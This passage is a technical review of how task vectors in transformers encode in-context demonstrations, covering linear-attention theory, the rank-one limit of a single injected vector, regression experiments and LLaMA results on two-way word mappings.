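In the ambiguous prompts, only the second and fourth demonstrations identify the task. For example, "make → made" must be the past tense, while "let → let" could be the past tense or copying. In the normal model, the second and fourth demonstrations get nearly all the weight on the capitalization task and most of it on the past-tense task. With ten past-tense demonstrations, three of them unambiguous, the share of attention on those three rose from 32% to 61% when the demonstrations could attend to each other.

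In the linear model, a demonstration's weight depends only on its position. Within each of these fits, the clear demonstrations were in the same positions in every prompt, so one set of weights worked for the whole batch. If "make → made" had changed position between prompts, no single set of weights could have weighted it correctly in all of them. The additive form still holds here, but only with weights that depend on the demonstrations' content.

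The weights for ordinary tasks also don't fully fit Dong and colleagues' finding that later demonstrations matter more. The isolated demonstrations follow that pattern, but in the normal model the second demonstration has the largest weight in both ordinary tasks above. The two measurements aren't quite comparable, though, because changing a demonstration can also affect the parts of all the later ones, while its fitted weight measures only how much its own part contributes. Differences in the models and the type of vector may matter too.

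Demonstrations could influence each other by changing how much attention each receives or what content each passes on. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects by combining the attention from one version of the model with the content from the other. In 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, prompt length and arrangement, the change in attention raised injection accuracy by at least five percentage points in 146, and the change in content did so in 56. On ordinary tasks, neither change made that much difference in 48 of 90 combinations.

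The content changes even where accuracy doesn't improve. With attention held fixed, the average function vectors with and without this change had cosine similarities between about 0.75 and 0.98. On ordinary tasks, the similarity fell with more demonstrations. So the demonstrations change the vectors being summed as well as their weights.

Differences in method may explain why interaction between demonstrations made little difference to half of the ordinary cases here, while Bakalova and colleagues found it essential for country capitals. Bakalova and colleagues measured the model's answers to complete prompts, and they also cut other connections, such as those from the demonstrations' inputs to the last arrow token. Wang and colleagues kept those connections and measured injection at the best layer and strength they could find. Scaling up a weak vector might compensate for some of what it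 lost when the demonstrations were isolated.

### One demonstration, or a label for the task?

Evidence about how a task vector forms can't establish that it is equivalent to a demonstration, because equivalence depends on how the later layers use the vector. Wang and colleagues offer a small theoretical model in which a function vector is a sum but doesn't work like a demonstration.

Wang and colleagues use a model with two possible tasks, A and B, where every answer is either 1 or −1. A nonlinear network turns each demonstration into a vector, and a softmax attention head takes a weighted average of these vectors. A second nonlinear network then computes the answer from this average and the query. Training penalizes wrong answers, large vectors and abrupt changes in the second network's output. They argue that, in any optimal solution that beats chance, all unambiguous demonstrations of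 task A produce the same vector, whatever their inputs and outputs. The head also gives less weight to ambiguous demonstrations than to unambiguous ones.

The average in this model is a label for the task. It contains no particular input or output, so the second network can't be using it as an input paired with an output. A language model has far more than two tasks to distinguish, so it may not work this way. But the example shows that additivity doesn't imply equivalence.

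Bakalova and colleagues ran experiments whose results fit both the label account and the linear account. They replaced what the last arrow token read from the demonstrations with activations from other demonstrations of the same task, and the model still performed well. When they used mismatched inputs and outputs instead, performance largely collapsed. They conclude that the connections from the demonstrations to that token carry information about the task and none about particular words. The linear account predicts the same results, because if the model only needs a valid demonstration of the task, any valid one will do.

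Another observation that seems to favor equivalence has the same weakness. If we convert a task vector directly into next-token probabilities, the most likely tokens are often possible outputs of the task, particularly in GPT-J. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the vector's output half, which they say contains a blend of the demonstrations' outputs. But a label for "name the capital" could also make capitals more likely without containing a blend of any particular capitals.

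How the heads choose among demonstrations is a stronger reason for doubt. In the standard theory of linear attention, a demonstration gets more weight when its input resembles the query. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the information that determines where the last arrow token attends. On most ambiguous tasks, corrupting the query mainly reduced the total attention on the demonstrations, while corrupting the demonstrations shifted attention from the clear ones to the ambiguous ones. The exception was capitalization, where the query had more influence on which demonstrations received attention. For the other tasks, the heads seem to select demonstrations that identify the task, as one would expect if they were building a label. This evidence is indirect, because later layers could still use the resulting vector as a demonstration.

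The direct evidence for equivalence comes from the small linear transformers that Dong and colleagues trained. For language models, the most informative test so far is whether injected vectors fail on tasks that a single demonstration can't convey.

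## Why does one injected vector allow only a rank-one mapping?

One demonstration of a linear task shows what the task does to one input, and therefore to every multiple of that input, but gives no information about inputs at right angles to it. If an injected task vector works as a single demonstration, it has the same limitation, however many demonstrations were used to make it. Dong and colleagues conclude that a single vector must fail on mappings of rank higher than one, and the ICLR version of their paper keeps this prediction.

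### From n outer products to one

Take an ordinary prompt first, in the one-token format. Write X for the matrix with columns x₁ to xₙ, and Y for the matrix with columns y₁ to yₙ. Apart from a constant factor, one layer of linear attention estimates the task W as

Ŵ = y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ = YXᵀ

Trained layers seem to use this estimate. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) chose weights by hand that make a linear-attention layer take exactly this gradient descent step. They then trained a layer on regression tasks. Its error matched that of one gradient descent step, and its predictions were almost the same. Blending the trained weights with the hand-chosen ones left the error unchanged, which suggests that training had found the same solution.

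Since Y = WX, the estimate equals W(XXᵀ). It covers every direction the inputs span, so its rank can be as high as the smaller of n and d, where d is the number of coordinates in each vector.

Injection leaves the toy model with a prompt of three tokens: the query (x | 0), the task vector (Xβ | Yβ) and the empty token (0 | 0) where the answer will form. The first layer copies x into the last token. The next layer then sums over the demonstrations as before, but there is only one, so

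Ŵ = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

This is a single outer product, so its rank is one. Building the vector from ten thousand demonstrations instead of ten changes Xβ and Yβ, but the sum still has only one term.

To see what this estimate gets right, let u = Xβ. Then Yβ = WXβ = Wu, and

Ŵ = (Wu)uᵀ

Any query x splits into a part along u and a part p perpendicular to u, so x = cu + p for some number c. The correct answer and the estimate are

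Wx = c(Wu) + Wp

Ŵx = (Wu)(u·x) = c|u|²(Wu)

The estimate maps the first part of the query correctly, apart from a factor of |u|² that the model can correct by rescaling, and maps the second part to zero.

The earlier task vector for doubling the first coordinate and tripling the second has u = (0.5, 0.5) and Wu = (1, 1.5). After rescaling, the estimate is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5). It correctly sends (1, 1) to (2, 3), because (1, 1) is a multiple of u. But it sends (1, −1) to (0, 0) instead of (2, −3), and (1, 0) to (1, 1.5) instead of (2, 0).

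The gap widens as the dimension d of the vectors grows. If queries are equally likely to point in any direction, on average only 1/d of a query's squared length lies along u. That is a quarter in the toy models Dong and colleagues trained, where d = 4, and a tenth when d = 10.

A single vector can't convey every rank-one mapping, so the limit is stricter than "rank one" suggests. Suppose the task is to compute 3x₁ + 5x₂, whose matrix is the single row (3, 5) and therefore has rank one. A vector made from the demonstration (1, 0) → 3 conveys only the rule 3x₁. To convey the whole task, u would have to point along (3, 5), and the model has no basis for selecting that direction until it has inferred the task. More generally, a rank-one task sends every input to a multiple of some vector a. The estimate is also a multiple of a, but its size or sign can be wrong.

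### Why extra layers do not help

The rank-one limit also holds for deeper models, even though they take more gradient descent steps. Dong and colleagues say only that the limit "naturally extends to multi-layer transformers", but the reason follows from a formula in their proof of Theorem 1.

At the critical points in the theorems, the matrix B that acts on output halves is a multiple of the identity. Each layer therefore changes a token's output half only by adding a weighted sum of the output halves in the prompt. The weights are scalars, though they may depend on the query and the task vector in complicated ways. In the injected prompt, the output halves start as 0, Yβ and 0. After one layer, each is a multiple of Yβ, and later layers can only combine these into other multiples of Yβ. The answer is also an output half, so it must be a multiple of Yβ.

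Gradient descent leads to the same conclusion. With one demonstration, u → Wu, each step is

Ŵ ← Ŵ + η(Wu − Ŵu)uᵀ

If Ŵ is a multiple of (Wu)uᵀ, the residual in brackets is a multiple of Wu, so the new Ŵ is also a multiple of (Wu)uᵀ. The extra steps bring the scale along u closer to the correct value. They can't change how Ŵ acts on directions perpendicular to u, because the demonstration produces no error there.

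The layers update the stored outputs directly instead of computing Ŵ explicitly. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a gradient descent step can change the data instead of the weights, by subtracting from each stored output the amount by which the step would change the corresponding prediction. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves this equivalence for linear transformers with any number of layers. Following the output halves is therefore enough to find the limit.

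After the first layer, the query's own token may hold a multiple of Yβ in its output half, and later layers can use this token as a second demonstration. The multiplier in front of Yβ may then depend on x nonlinearly, so that doubling the query no longer doubles the answer. Strictly speaking, such a mapping isn't a matrix and has no rank. But the part of the limit that matters here still holds, because all the outputs lie on the line through Yβ.

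### How many vectors would be enough

Now suppose that the prompt contains k task vectors with different weights, β₁ to βₖ, each in a token of its own. Writing uⱼ for Xβⱼ, the estimate becomes

Ŵ = (Yβ₁)(Xβ₁)ᵀ + … + (Yβₖ)(Xβₖ)ᵀ = W(u₁u₁ᵀ + … + uₖuₖᵀ)

This is a sum of k outer products, so its rank is at most k. The argument about layers also applies, since the layers can only recombine Yβ₁, …, Yβₖ. The model therefore needs at least r vectors to reproduce a task of rank r exactly.

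The vectors also have to differ. Injecting the same vector k times multiplies the estimate by k and leaves its rank at one. In the ideal case, u₁ to uₖ are perpendicular and of length 1, and the estimate equals W in every direction they span. If they overlap, they interfere with each other. For two vectors of length 1, the query u₁ produces

Ŵu₁ = Wu₁ + (u₂·u₁)(Wu₂)

The second term is unwanted interference from the other vector. Extra layers can remove it by performing more gradient descent steps, but they can't add a direction that none of the vectors covers.

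Ordinary prompts have a similar limit. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes linear attention as a memory that stores pairs as outer products. Recall without interference requires perpendicular inputs, and a d-dimensional space can hold at most d of them. According to *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025), when the inputs are not perpendicular, interference grows in proportion to the number of stored pairs and shrinks as d increases. A long prompt can therefore exceed the memory's capacity, although a single task vector uses very little of it.

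With the weights that Proposition 3 requires, the vectors together give a multiple of YXᵀ, the estimate from the full prompt, so none of that estimate is lost. But this takes at least as many vectors as demonstrations, so there is much less reason to compress the demonstrations.

### Proposition 4 and two-way mappings

Dong and colleagues wanted a kind of task that a rank-one matrix provably can't do and that they could give to a language model. They chose two-way mappings, which combine a mapping with its inverse, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". By Proposition 4, a rank-one matrix W can swap two non-zero vectors x and y (Wx = y and Wy = x) only if y = x or y = −x.

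The proof is short. Write W as abᵀ.

1. Since y = Wx = a(b·x), y is a multiple of a. Since x = Wy = a(b·y), so is x.
2. Two non-zero multiples of the same vector are multiples of each other, so y = cx for some number c.
3. Applying W to both sides gives Wy = c(Wx) = cy = c²x.
4. But Wy = x, so c² = 1, and c is either 1 or −1.

Both exceptions are possible, since W = xxᵀ/|x|² gives y = x and W = −xxᵀ/|x|² gives y = −x.

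A rank-one matrix can copy a vector or negate it, but it can't swap two vectors that lie along different lines. Dong and colleagues match the copying task to copying a vector and the antonym task to negating one, so they expect a single vector to handle both tasks, even though it fails on other two-way tasks.

Proposition 4 is about a single pair, and its exceptions no longer hold when there are more pairs. A matrix that copies both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be the identity, and one that negates both must be minus the identity. Both matrices have rank two. Copying 26 letters with independent representations requires a matrix of rank 26, and so does mapping 26 lower-case letters to 26 independent capitals, even in one direction only. Taken literally, the rank limit rules out nearly all the tasks that researchers have used to test injection, whether one-way or two-way. Proposition 4 applies specifically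 to two-way tasks only because a single pair is enough to make them impossible.

### The swap in numbers

The smallest example is the swap of two coordinates, with e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The demonstrations are e₁ → e₂ and e₂ → e₁. If a model collects them with equal weights of 1/√2, the task vector holds

Xβ = (1/√2, 1/√2) and Yβ = (1/√2, 1/√2)

The input half and the output half are identical because the blend of the two inputs is also the blend of the two outputs. The vector would therefore be the same if the task were copying instead of swapping. The outer product of the two halves is the matrix with every entry ½, which sends both e₁ and e₂ to (½, ½), so the right and wrong answers get equal scores.

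A second task vector with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 holds

Xβ = (1/√2, −1/√2) and Yβ = (−1/√2, 1/√2)

Its outer product has rows (−½, ½) and (½, −½). Adding the two matrices gives

- first row: (½ − ½, ½ + ½) = (0, 1)
- second row: (½ + ½, ½ − ½) = (1, 0)

which is exactly the swap. The two vectors also correspond to the two exceptions in Proposition 4. The swap leaves (1, 1) as it is and negates (1, −1). The first vector conveys the copying part, and the second conveys the negating part.

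Unequal positive weights break the tie, but the model still gets only one of the two inputs right. With weights β₁ and β₂, the single-vector estimate sends e₁ to (β₁β₂, β₁²) and e₂ to (β₂², β₁β₂). Suppose the model answers with whichever coordinate is larger. If both weights are positive and β₁ is larger, it gets e₁ right and e₂ wrong. If β₂ is larger, it gets e₂ right and e₁ wrong.

With weights of opposite sign, however, a single vector gives the right answer for both inputs. The second vector above sends e₁ to (−½, ½) and e₂ to (½, −½), and in each case the larger coordinate is the correct one. This doesn't contradict Proposition 4, which requires the outputs to equal e₂ and e₁ exactly. A language model answers correctly whenever the right word has the highest score, even if it doesn't reproduce the mapping exactly. Linear attention allows negative weights but softmax doesn't, so the tie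 is a more natural guess for a language model than this case.

A rank-one matrix stops working with more words, because all its outputs are multiples of one vector, v. If the model scores each word by its dot product with the output, the top word is the one that scores highest for v when the multiplier is positive, and the one that scores highest for −v when it is negative. A model that relied on such a matrix alone could therefore give only two different answers. Yet Hendel, Geva and Globerson got LLaMA 13B to capitalize lower-case letters with 94% accuracy by injecting one vector, so the model can't have relied on such a matrix alone.

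### What the derivation assumes

The derivation makes five assumptions, some more important than others: attention is linear, each layer has a single head, the input and output halves stay separate, the injected vector is the same for every query, and the model's weights contain no knowledge of the task.

Linear attention turns out to be less important than one might expect. In 2021, He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, analyzed prefix tuning, a method that trains a few extra vectors for each attention head to read alongside the prompt. Their analysis keeps the softmax. With l extra vectors, a head's output becomes

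(1 − λ) × (original output) + λ × (weighted average of the l extra vectors)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the query. The added part is always a combination of the same l vectors. With only one extra vector, the average is just that vector, and the query determines only how far the output moves toward it. So the softmax doesn't lift the limit for one head in one layer.

The result for a single head does not carry over directly to a whole network, because the altered output affects every later layer. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) splits the head's output in much the same way, but in its experiments prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of language models. Feed-forward networks also bend the line of possible outputs into a curve, which can pass close to many different answers.

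Several heads together can exceed rank one, because each head has its own matrices and can turn the same task vector into a different outer product. Thirty-two heads could in principle produce a matrix of rank 32 from one vector. The swap needs only two. Let S be the swap matrix, and suppose the prompt contains only the demonstration e₁ → e₂. The first head contributes e₂e₁ᵀ as usual. The second applies S to both the input and the output and contributes (Se₂)(Se₁)ᵀ = e₁e₂ᵀ, which completes the swap.

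But the second head got its half of the mapping from its own weights, which give the right answer only when the task does to the second coordinate the mirror image of what it does to the first, as the swap does but most tasks don't. For a task that doubles the first coordinate and triples the second, the same two heads, given the demonstration (1, 0) → (2, 0), would double both. In the toy model, every training prompt uses a new random W, so there is no such regularity to learn. If the training tasks shared a structure, B would not need to be a multiple of the identity, and two layers with one head each could do what these two heads do.

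Keeping the halves separate prevents the query from entering the answer directly. Suppose the task is to add a fixed vector to the input. One demonstration u → v is enough to find that vector, v − u. A model that returns x + (v − u) is right for every x, and its outputs point in all directions. The toy model can't compute this answer because nothing in its input halves can reach its output halves.

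The limit also disappears if the vector can depend on the query. For a query x of length 1, a vector with u = x gives the estimate (Wx)xᵀ, which sends x to exactly Wx. Each query then gets its own rank-one matrix, and together these matrices can reproduce any W. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar difference in practice, with 55.72% accuracy from adding the same vector for every query and 75.21% from using a matrix to compute the added vector from each query's hidden state.

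The assumption that the model has no stored knowledge of the mapping is probably the hardest to defend for a language model. In the toy model, the prompt is the only source of information about W, so any information the vector leaves out is lost. A language model has often seen countries next to their capitals in its training data. If its weights already contain that mapping, the vector only has to indicate which mapping to use, and the rank of the mapping does not limit how well this works. The rank limit should therefore show most clearly on regression tasks with a new random W, which the weights cannot already contain.

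## What happens to injected vectors on regression tasks?

In the linear transformers that the theory describes, an injected vector does about as well as a single demonstration, as predicted. But Dong and colleagues tested injection only on regression tasks of rank one, so they derived the failure on higher-rank regression tasks without measuring it. Results from small transformers with ordinary softmax attention are harder to reconcile with the theory. In some, one vector conveys more than one demonstration could, and in others it conveys almost nothing.

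### The test on linear transformers

For each setting of their toy model (up to three layers, vectors of four numbers, 5 to 30 demonstrations), Dong and colleagues trained 40 models from different random starts. In a model trained on the three-token format, they took the last arrow's hidden state after the first layer and injected it into a prompt that contained only the query. The resulting error followed the same pattern as that of an ordinary prompt with one demonstration.

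They average this error over all prompt lengths, which hides any difference between a vector made from 5 demonstrations and one made from 30. Still, if longer prompts had produced much better vectors, the average error should have been lower than the error with a single demonstration.

The tasks in this test were easier than those in training. In training, the random matrix W almost always had rank four. For the injection test, Dong and colleagues drew two random vectors and set W = w₁w₂ᵀ, so every task had rank one. They mention this only in the appendix. They also rescaled the outputs before measuring the error, to imitate the layer normalization in language models.

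With these two choices, the single-demonstration estimate can be wrong only in its sign, because a rank-one task limits its errors to size and sign, and rescaling corrects the size.

If w₁ = (1, 2) and w₂ = (3, 1), the correct answer for the query (1, −1) is (2, 4). The demonstration (1, 0) → (3, 6) gives a single-demonstration estimate of (3, 6), which is correct after rescaling, but (0, 1) → (1, 2) gives (−1, −2), which has the wrong sign. In four dimensions, one random demonstration gives the right sign about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The injected vector matched one demonstration, but one demonstration isn't much help here. Four independent demonstrations contain enough information to answer every query correctly.

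The model's design doesn't make the arrow weight inputs and outputs alike. If the two sets of weights had been unrelated, the signs would have been right only about half the time. Given the match, training evidently aligned the weights, as Theorem 2 requires.

This result is weaker evidence that task vectors in general work like single demonstrations. A rank-one matrix of this size contains seven independent numbers and the hidden state has eight, so one vector was large enough to hold the whole task. The arrow in this model couldn't use that capacity because it can collect only a weighted sum in the first layer, but a more flexible model might.

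### The prediction for higher rank

The theory also predicts how large the error should be when a single vector is injected on a full-rank task. Suppose the entries of W and of the query are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. With d = 4, the correct answer has an average squared length of 16, one unit for each entry of W. On average, 1/d of this, or a quarter, lies along one direction u, so an estimate that is perfect along u and zero elsewhere has an average squared error of 12.

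A single step of gradient descent would do worse than this, because the layer has to use the same step size however long u is. The best fixed step size removes only a sixth of the error. More layers can raise this fraction toward a quarter, but not above it.

The same fraction applies to rank-one tasks, because a random direction u also captures, on average, a quarter of the squared length of w₂. A single random demonstration is therefore as inadequate for a rank-one task as for a rank-four task, measured by plain squared error. Rank matters only in the best case, where u points along w₂ and one vector conveys the whole task. The toy model cannot favor that case because it weights demonstrations by position.

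The June 2025 paper doesn't test the prediction directly, although doing so would have been easy because the models had already learned from full-rank tasks. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Dong and colleagues say they confirmed the high-rank failure "on practical LLMs" but don't mention regression.

The test would probably give the predicted result, because the algebra closely describes models this simple. But we might not learn much from it, because a full-rank W contains 16 independent numbers, twice as many as the toy model's hidden state, so a vector that encoded the task in a completely different way would probably fail too.

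### Regression with softmax attention

Yang and colleagues trained a more realistic small model, built like GPT-2, with softmax attention and feed-forward networks. The smallest version had three layers and 64-dimensional hidden states, and its prompts contained up to 63 demonstrations. Each task mapped six input numbers to one output number, y = w·x, so every task had rank one. These experiments can test whether a single injected vector works like a single demonstration, but not whether it fails on tasks of higher rank.

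In this setup, the task vector comes from the token that holds a demonstration's output. Injection copies it into a placeholder token at the start of a new prompt that otherwise contains only the query. With three layers, the mean squared error after injection was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a model that has no information about the task.

One demonstration couldn't have achieved this result, even with the model's prior knowledge. In training, w always lay near one of six fixed centres. The baseline of 1.2 fits a standard deviation of ¼ for each coefficient around its centre. (The paper gives ¼ as the variance, which would imply a higher baseline and strengthen the comparison below.) A demonstration determines w along only one of six directions. Even if the model knew the right centre, the other five directions would leave an average squared error of 5 × (¼)², or about 0.31. In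 practice, one demonstration often wouldn't be enough to identify the centre, so the error would be higher.

The injected vector must therefore combine information from several demonstrations in a way that a fixed weighted sum, used as a single demonstration, can't. In one head of the second layer, each output token attended to itself and to the previous output token, which suggests how the information is combined. Yang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a running update of the model's information about the task.

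None of this violates the rank limit. A model that has already computed w could store a demonstration whose input points along w, even though nothing like it appeared in the prompt. That one demonstration would convey the whole task. This would fit the 2026 wording of the conjecture, but it would contradict the 2025 wording if the stored demonstration isn't a linear combination of the demonstrations in the prompt.

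Yang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' account of the arrow token. They found task vectors when each output came directly after its input, but no evidence of task encoding when a token separated the two, as in "hot → cold". They suggest that a language model trained on real text can use the arrow's meaning as an anchor for summarizing the task, but that a separator has no such role in a synthetic prompt with fixed positions. Yet the linear transformers did store usable vectors at such tokens. Those models had explicit information about position, and their arrows could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Yang and colleagues' models lacked both features, which may explain the difference.

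### Weak vectors for rank-one tasks

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of inputs from four to nine and the number of layers from three to eight. Injection worked best with four to seven inputs and three to five layers, but even in those settings the vectors were mostly noisy. Deeper models spread information about the task over several layers, so no single hidden state contained it. With eight layers, injection did little better than chance, although the same models could do the task from demonstrations.

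Adding demonstrations didn't reliably improve the vectors. They were clearest just as the model's ordinary error levelled off, and after that they tended to deteriorate. With five inputs and four layers, for example, the clearest vector came at around the fourth demonstration, and later vectors were close to random. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first learns the task in a compact form and then distributes the information more widely across the context. The decline doesn't fit the idea that the vector simply averages the demonstrations, in which case it should have kept improving, or that it works as one fixed-weight demonstration, in which case it should have stayed about as good.

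All the tasks in these regression experiments had rank one, so rank can't explain these failures. When injection fails in a language model, the cause may likewise be that the hidden state the researcher copied doesn't contain the task, even though the model can perform it well.

### Training a model to use one vector

If ordinary training leaves the task scattered, one remedy is to train the model to gather it in one place. Yang and colleagues did this by adding a second term to the training error:

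total error = error on the full prompt + error on a new query with only the injected vector

The second term works as follows.

1. Choose a layer in advance, such as the fifth of eight.
2. After each demonstration, take the hidden state of its output token at that layer.
3. Inject it into a prompt with only the placeholder and a new query.
4. Measure the error of the answer, and adjust the weights to reduce this error together with the ordinary one.

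The model can lower the second error only by putting the task into the chosen hidden state and learning to read it from there. Training this way also removes the need to search for the best layer afterwards.

Without the extra term, eight-layer models were close to chance after injection. With it, they did nearly as well from one vector as from the full prompt of 63 demonstrations, as long as the chosen layer was a middle or later one. Adding the term left their accuracy with full prompts about the same.

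The models with strong task vectors also did as well as or better than normally trained ones on prompts unlike any in their training. On regression, the new task was to apply w to the squares of the inputs, and models with the vector at the fifth or seventh layer did slightly better. The benefit was much greater on a whole-number task, y = (ax + b) mod 1000, where a and b changed partway through the prompt, perhaps because the models with strong task vectors learned to ignore the demonstrations from before the change.

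So a single vector can convey a linear task with six coefficients almost perfectly if the model learns to store and read the task that way. Repeating this training with a task that has several outputs would be informative. A hidden state of 64 numbers has room for a full-rank 4 × 4 matrix, so a failure would be much better evidence of a limit on how the model uses the vector than a failure in the eight-number toy model. If the training succeeded, the rank limit would apply only to models that treat the vector as a demonstration.

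### Choosing the vector more carefully

Besides training the whole model, another way to get a better vector is to optimize how much each attention head contributes to it. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Hu and colleagues (2025) defined the task vector as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs and used gradient descent to find the weights. They also introduced a regression benchmark to test whether a vector preserves the function that the demonstrations define when conditions differ from those in training.

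Saglam and colleagues found that existing methods for extracting task vectors worked less well on other kinds of data than on text. Their own method worked on both text and regression. It also produces one vector per task, so the number of vectors can't explain the difference, and at least some of the earlier failures must have come from how researchers built the vector.

*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* also attributes the improvement to the last hidden state, based on ablation studies that remove parts of the method to see what matters. After injection, the distribution of this state comes to resemble that of a model that has learned the task well from demonstrations. This explanation differs from the rank limit, because a vector can contain the right information and still fail if it pushes later hidden states outside the range that the model normally produces.

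### Sums of tasks instead of demonstrations

Another complication is that the test task may have appeared in training. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on a finite set of tasks instead of a new random task for every prompt. For regression, they used 16 layers, six inputs and a single noisy output. They defined a task vector as the average hidden state for a task minus the average over all tasks.

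For familiar tasks, they found that the hidden state was roughly a weighted average of these task vectors. The weights behaved like probabilities. After a few demonstrations, the weight could be spread over several plausible tasks, and with more demonstrations it shifted to the right one. This is also a linear combination, but of vectors for tasks the model learned in training, and the demonstrations only determine the weights.

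A blend of familiar tasks can't represent every new task. Yan and colleagues found that models could often handle new tasks, but only if they had trained on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks. These models relied on statistics of the prompt, which they stored in directions nearly perpendicular to the familiar task vectors. For regression, the relevant statistic is an estimate of w from the demonstrations.

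Dong and colleagues' toy models are closer to the second case, and a language model asked for a country's capital is probably closer to the first. Regression on random matrices is therefore a poor guide to how well a language model's task vector performs on a high-rank mapping the model already knows.

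## What happens to injected vectors on two-way word mappings?

A single injected vector usually fails on two-way mappings. In LLaMA 7B, a vector for capitalizing letters works 91% of the time and one for lowercasing them works 99% of the time, but one for switching the case of any letter works only 55% of the time. Dong and colleagues use this failure as their main evidence that the rank limit applies to real language models. Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, extends the claim to vectors learned through training rather than taken from a prompt, but the preprint's results don't fit that broader claim well.

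### Building a two-way task

A two-way task starts from a list of one-to-one input-output pairs. Some demonstrations give a pair forwards and others backwards, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d".

Dong and colleagues built eight tasks like this. One switches the case of a letter, and three translate between English and French, Italian or Spanish. Another three switch between the present tense and the "-ing" form, the past tense or the past participle, and the last switches between singular and plural. In each task, the model has to recognize which of the two sets the query belongs to and then find its partner in the other set.

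The demonstrations don't contradict each other, because each input has only one right answer. But if a prompt mixes two tasks with the same inputs, such as translating English words into German and into Italian, a new English word has two acceptable answers. Language models tend to give some probability to both, a behavior known as task superposition.

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) injected weighted averages of two tasks' vectors into Llama-3 8B, varying the proportions. For the two translation tasks, the German and Italian answers were usually still the two most likely words, although irrelevant words got more probability than they did with mixed demonstrations. An average of two vectors can therefore convey some of both tasks. That is enough for superposition but not for a two-way task. If a vector makes both "d" and "D" likely, the model still has to use the query to choose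 between them.

Words are also more ambiguous than letters. "Pain" is both an English word and the French for bread, and "come" is both a present tense and a past participle. Such words have two defensible answers in a two-way task, which might explain some of the errors on translation and verbs, even with a full prompt.

### The results in LLaMA 7B

Dong and colleagues compared a prompt of ten demonstrations with a vector made from ten demonstrations. Each cell below shows accuracy with the full prompt, followed by accuracy with the injected vector.

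| Mapping | One way | Reverse | Both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 1.00, 0.91 | 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.82, 0.70 | 0.54, 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.84, 0.78 | 0.82, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.89, 0.75 | 0.64, 0.43 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.99, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.97 | 0.80, 0.41 |
| Present and past | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.52, 0.33 |
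| Present and past participle | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.94, 0.65 | 0.55, 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88, 0.78 | 0.94, 0.89 | 0.76, 0.51 |

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper by Dong and colleagues seems to keep these figures. An online summary of that version gives the same numbers for case, French, the past tense and plurals.

The injected vector does nearly as well as the full prompt on most one-way tasks, but much worse on every two-way task. A poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the gap, because Dong and colleagues tried every layer in their language model experiments and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test prompts. If anything, this selection overstates the vector's accuracy.

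The paper describes the two-way scores as near random, meaning 50%, but half of the one-way accuracy is a better baseline because the model makes some mistakes even when the direction is clear. If a vector encoded which two sets of words to connect but not the direction, the model would choose the right direction about half the time and score about half its one-way accuracy. Averaged over the eight mappings, this prediction is 0.42, which is also the average of the actual two-way scores. Scores on individual tasks differ from their predictions by up to 0.14, with the past tense furthest below and Italian and plurals furthest above.

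A model that always mapped words in the same direction would also get about half the queries right, so this match doesn't mean that the model is choosing at random.

### The right letter in the wrong case

On case switching, Dong and colleagues found that the model with an injected vector can predict the correct letter but fails to distinguish upper from lower case. When it gets the case wrong, it repeats the query. For example, given "D", it answers "D" instead of "d".

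That is the error one would expect from the algebra of the swap, because an equally weighted sum of the demonstrations is the same vector for swapping as for copying. But a model that had only learned to capitalize would also answer "D" to "D". Separate results for lower-case and upper-case queries would easily distinguish these explanations, because a model that always capitalizes would get nearly all the lower-case queries right and nearly all the upper-case ones wrong. Dong and colleagues don't report the two kinds of query separately.

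Whatever the reason, the injected vector loses the direction of the mapping but still conveys a good deal about the task, since the model keeps to the right letter out of 26.

### Where the full prompt is also weak

Case switching is the only one of the eight tasks where the full prompt is as accurate in both directions together as in one direction alone. For present and past tenses, its accuracy falls from 98% and 99% one way to 52% both ways. Guessing the direction would give about 49%, so ten demonstrations hardly help LLaMA 7B choose a direction on this task. The vector scores even lower, at 33%, but this can't show that compressing the demonstrations lost information about direction if the model was barely using that information with the full prompt.

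French and the past participle are only a little better, at 54% and 55%, compared with 41% and 44% for guessing. Case switching, the "-ing" form and plurals are stronger evidence for the rank limit, because the full prompt scores at least 76% on them and the vector loses between a quarter and a half of the queries. Italian and Spanish fall in between.

The failure isn't limited to LLaMA 7B. Dong and colleagues also tested two larger models on all eight two-way tasks. With a single vector injected into a bare query, LLaMA 13B scored 51% on average and Pythia 12B scored 42%, compared with about 8% and 10% for the query alone.

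The same experiments roughly test the idea that a task vector works like one demonstration. In LLaMA 13B, a prompt with a single ordinary demonstration scored 45% on the two-way tasks, not far below the vector's 51%. In Pythia 12B, both scored 42%. These similar scores are weaker support for the idea than they seem, because one demonstration can show only one direction of a two-way task and the model mostly has to guess the other.

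The vector and one ordinary demonstration give different results on one-way tasks. On the nine linguistic tasks, which cover grammar and antonyms, the vector scored 85% in LLaMA 13B and the demonstration scored 56%. If a task vector is equivalent to one demonstration, it would have to be an unusually good one to score that high. The ICLR wording, "representative demonstrations", allows for this, but then no ordinary demonstration can be a fair substitute for the vector in the test.

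### Copying and antonyms

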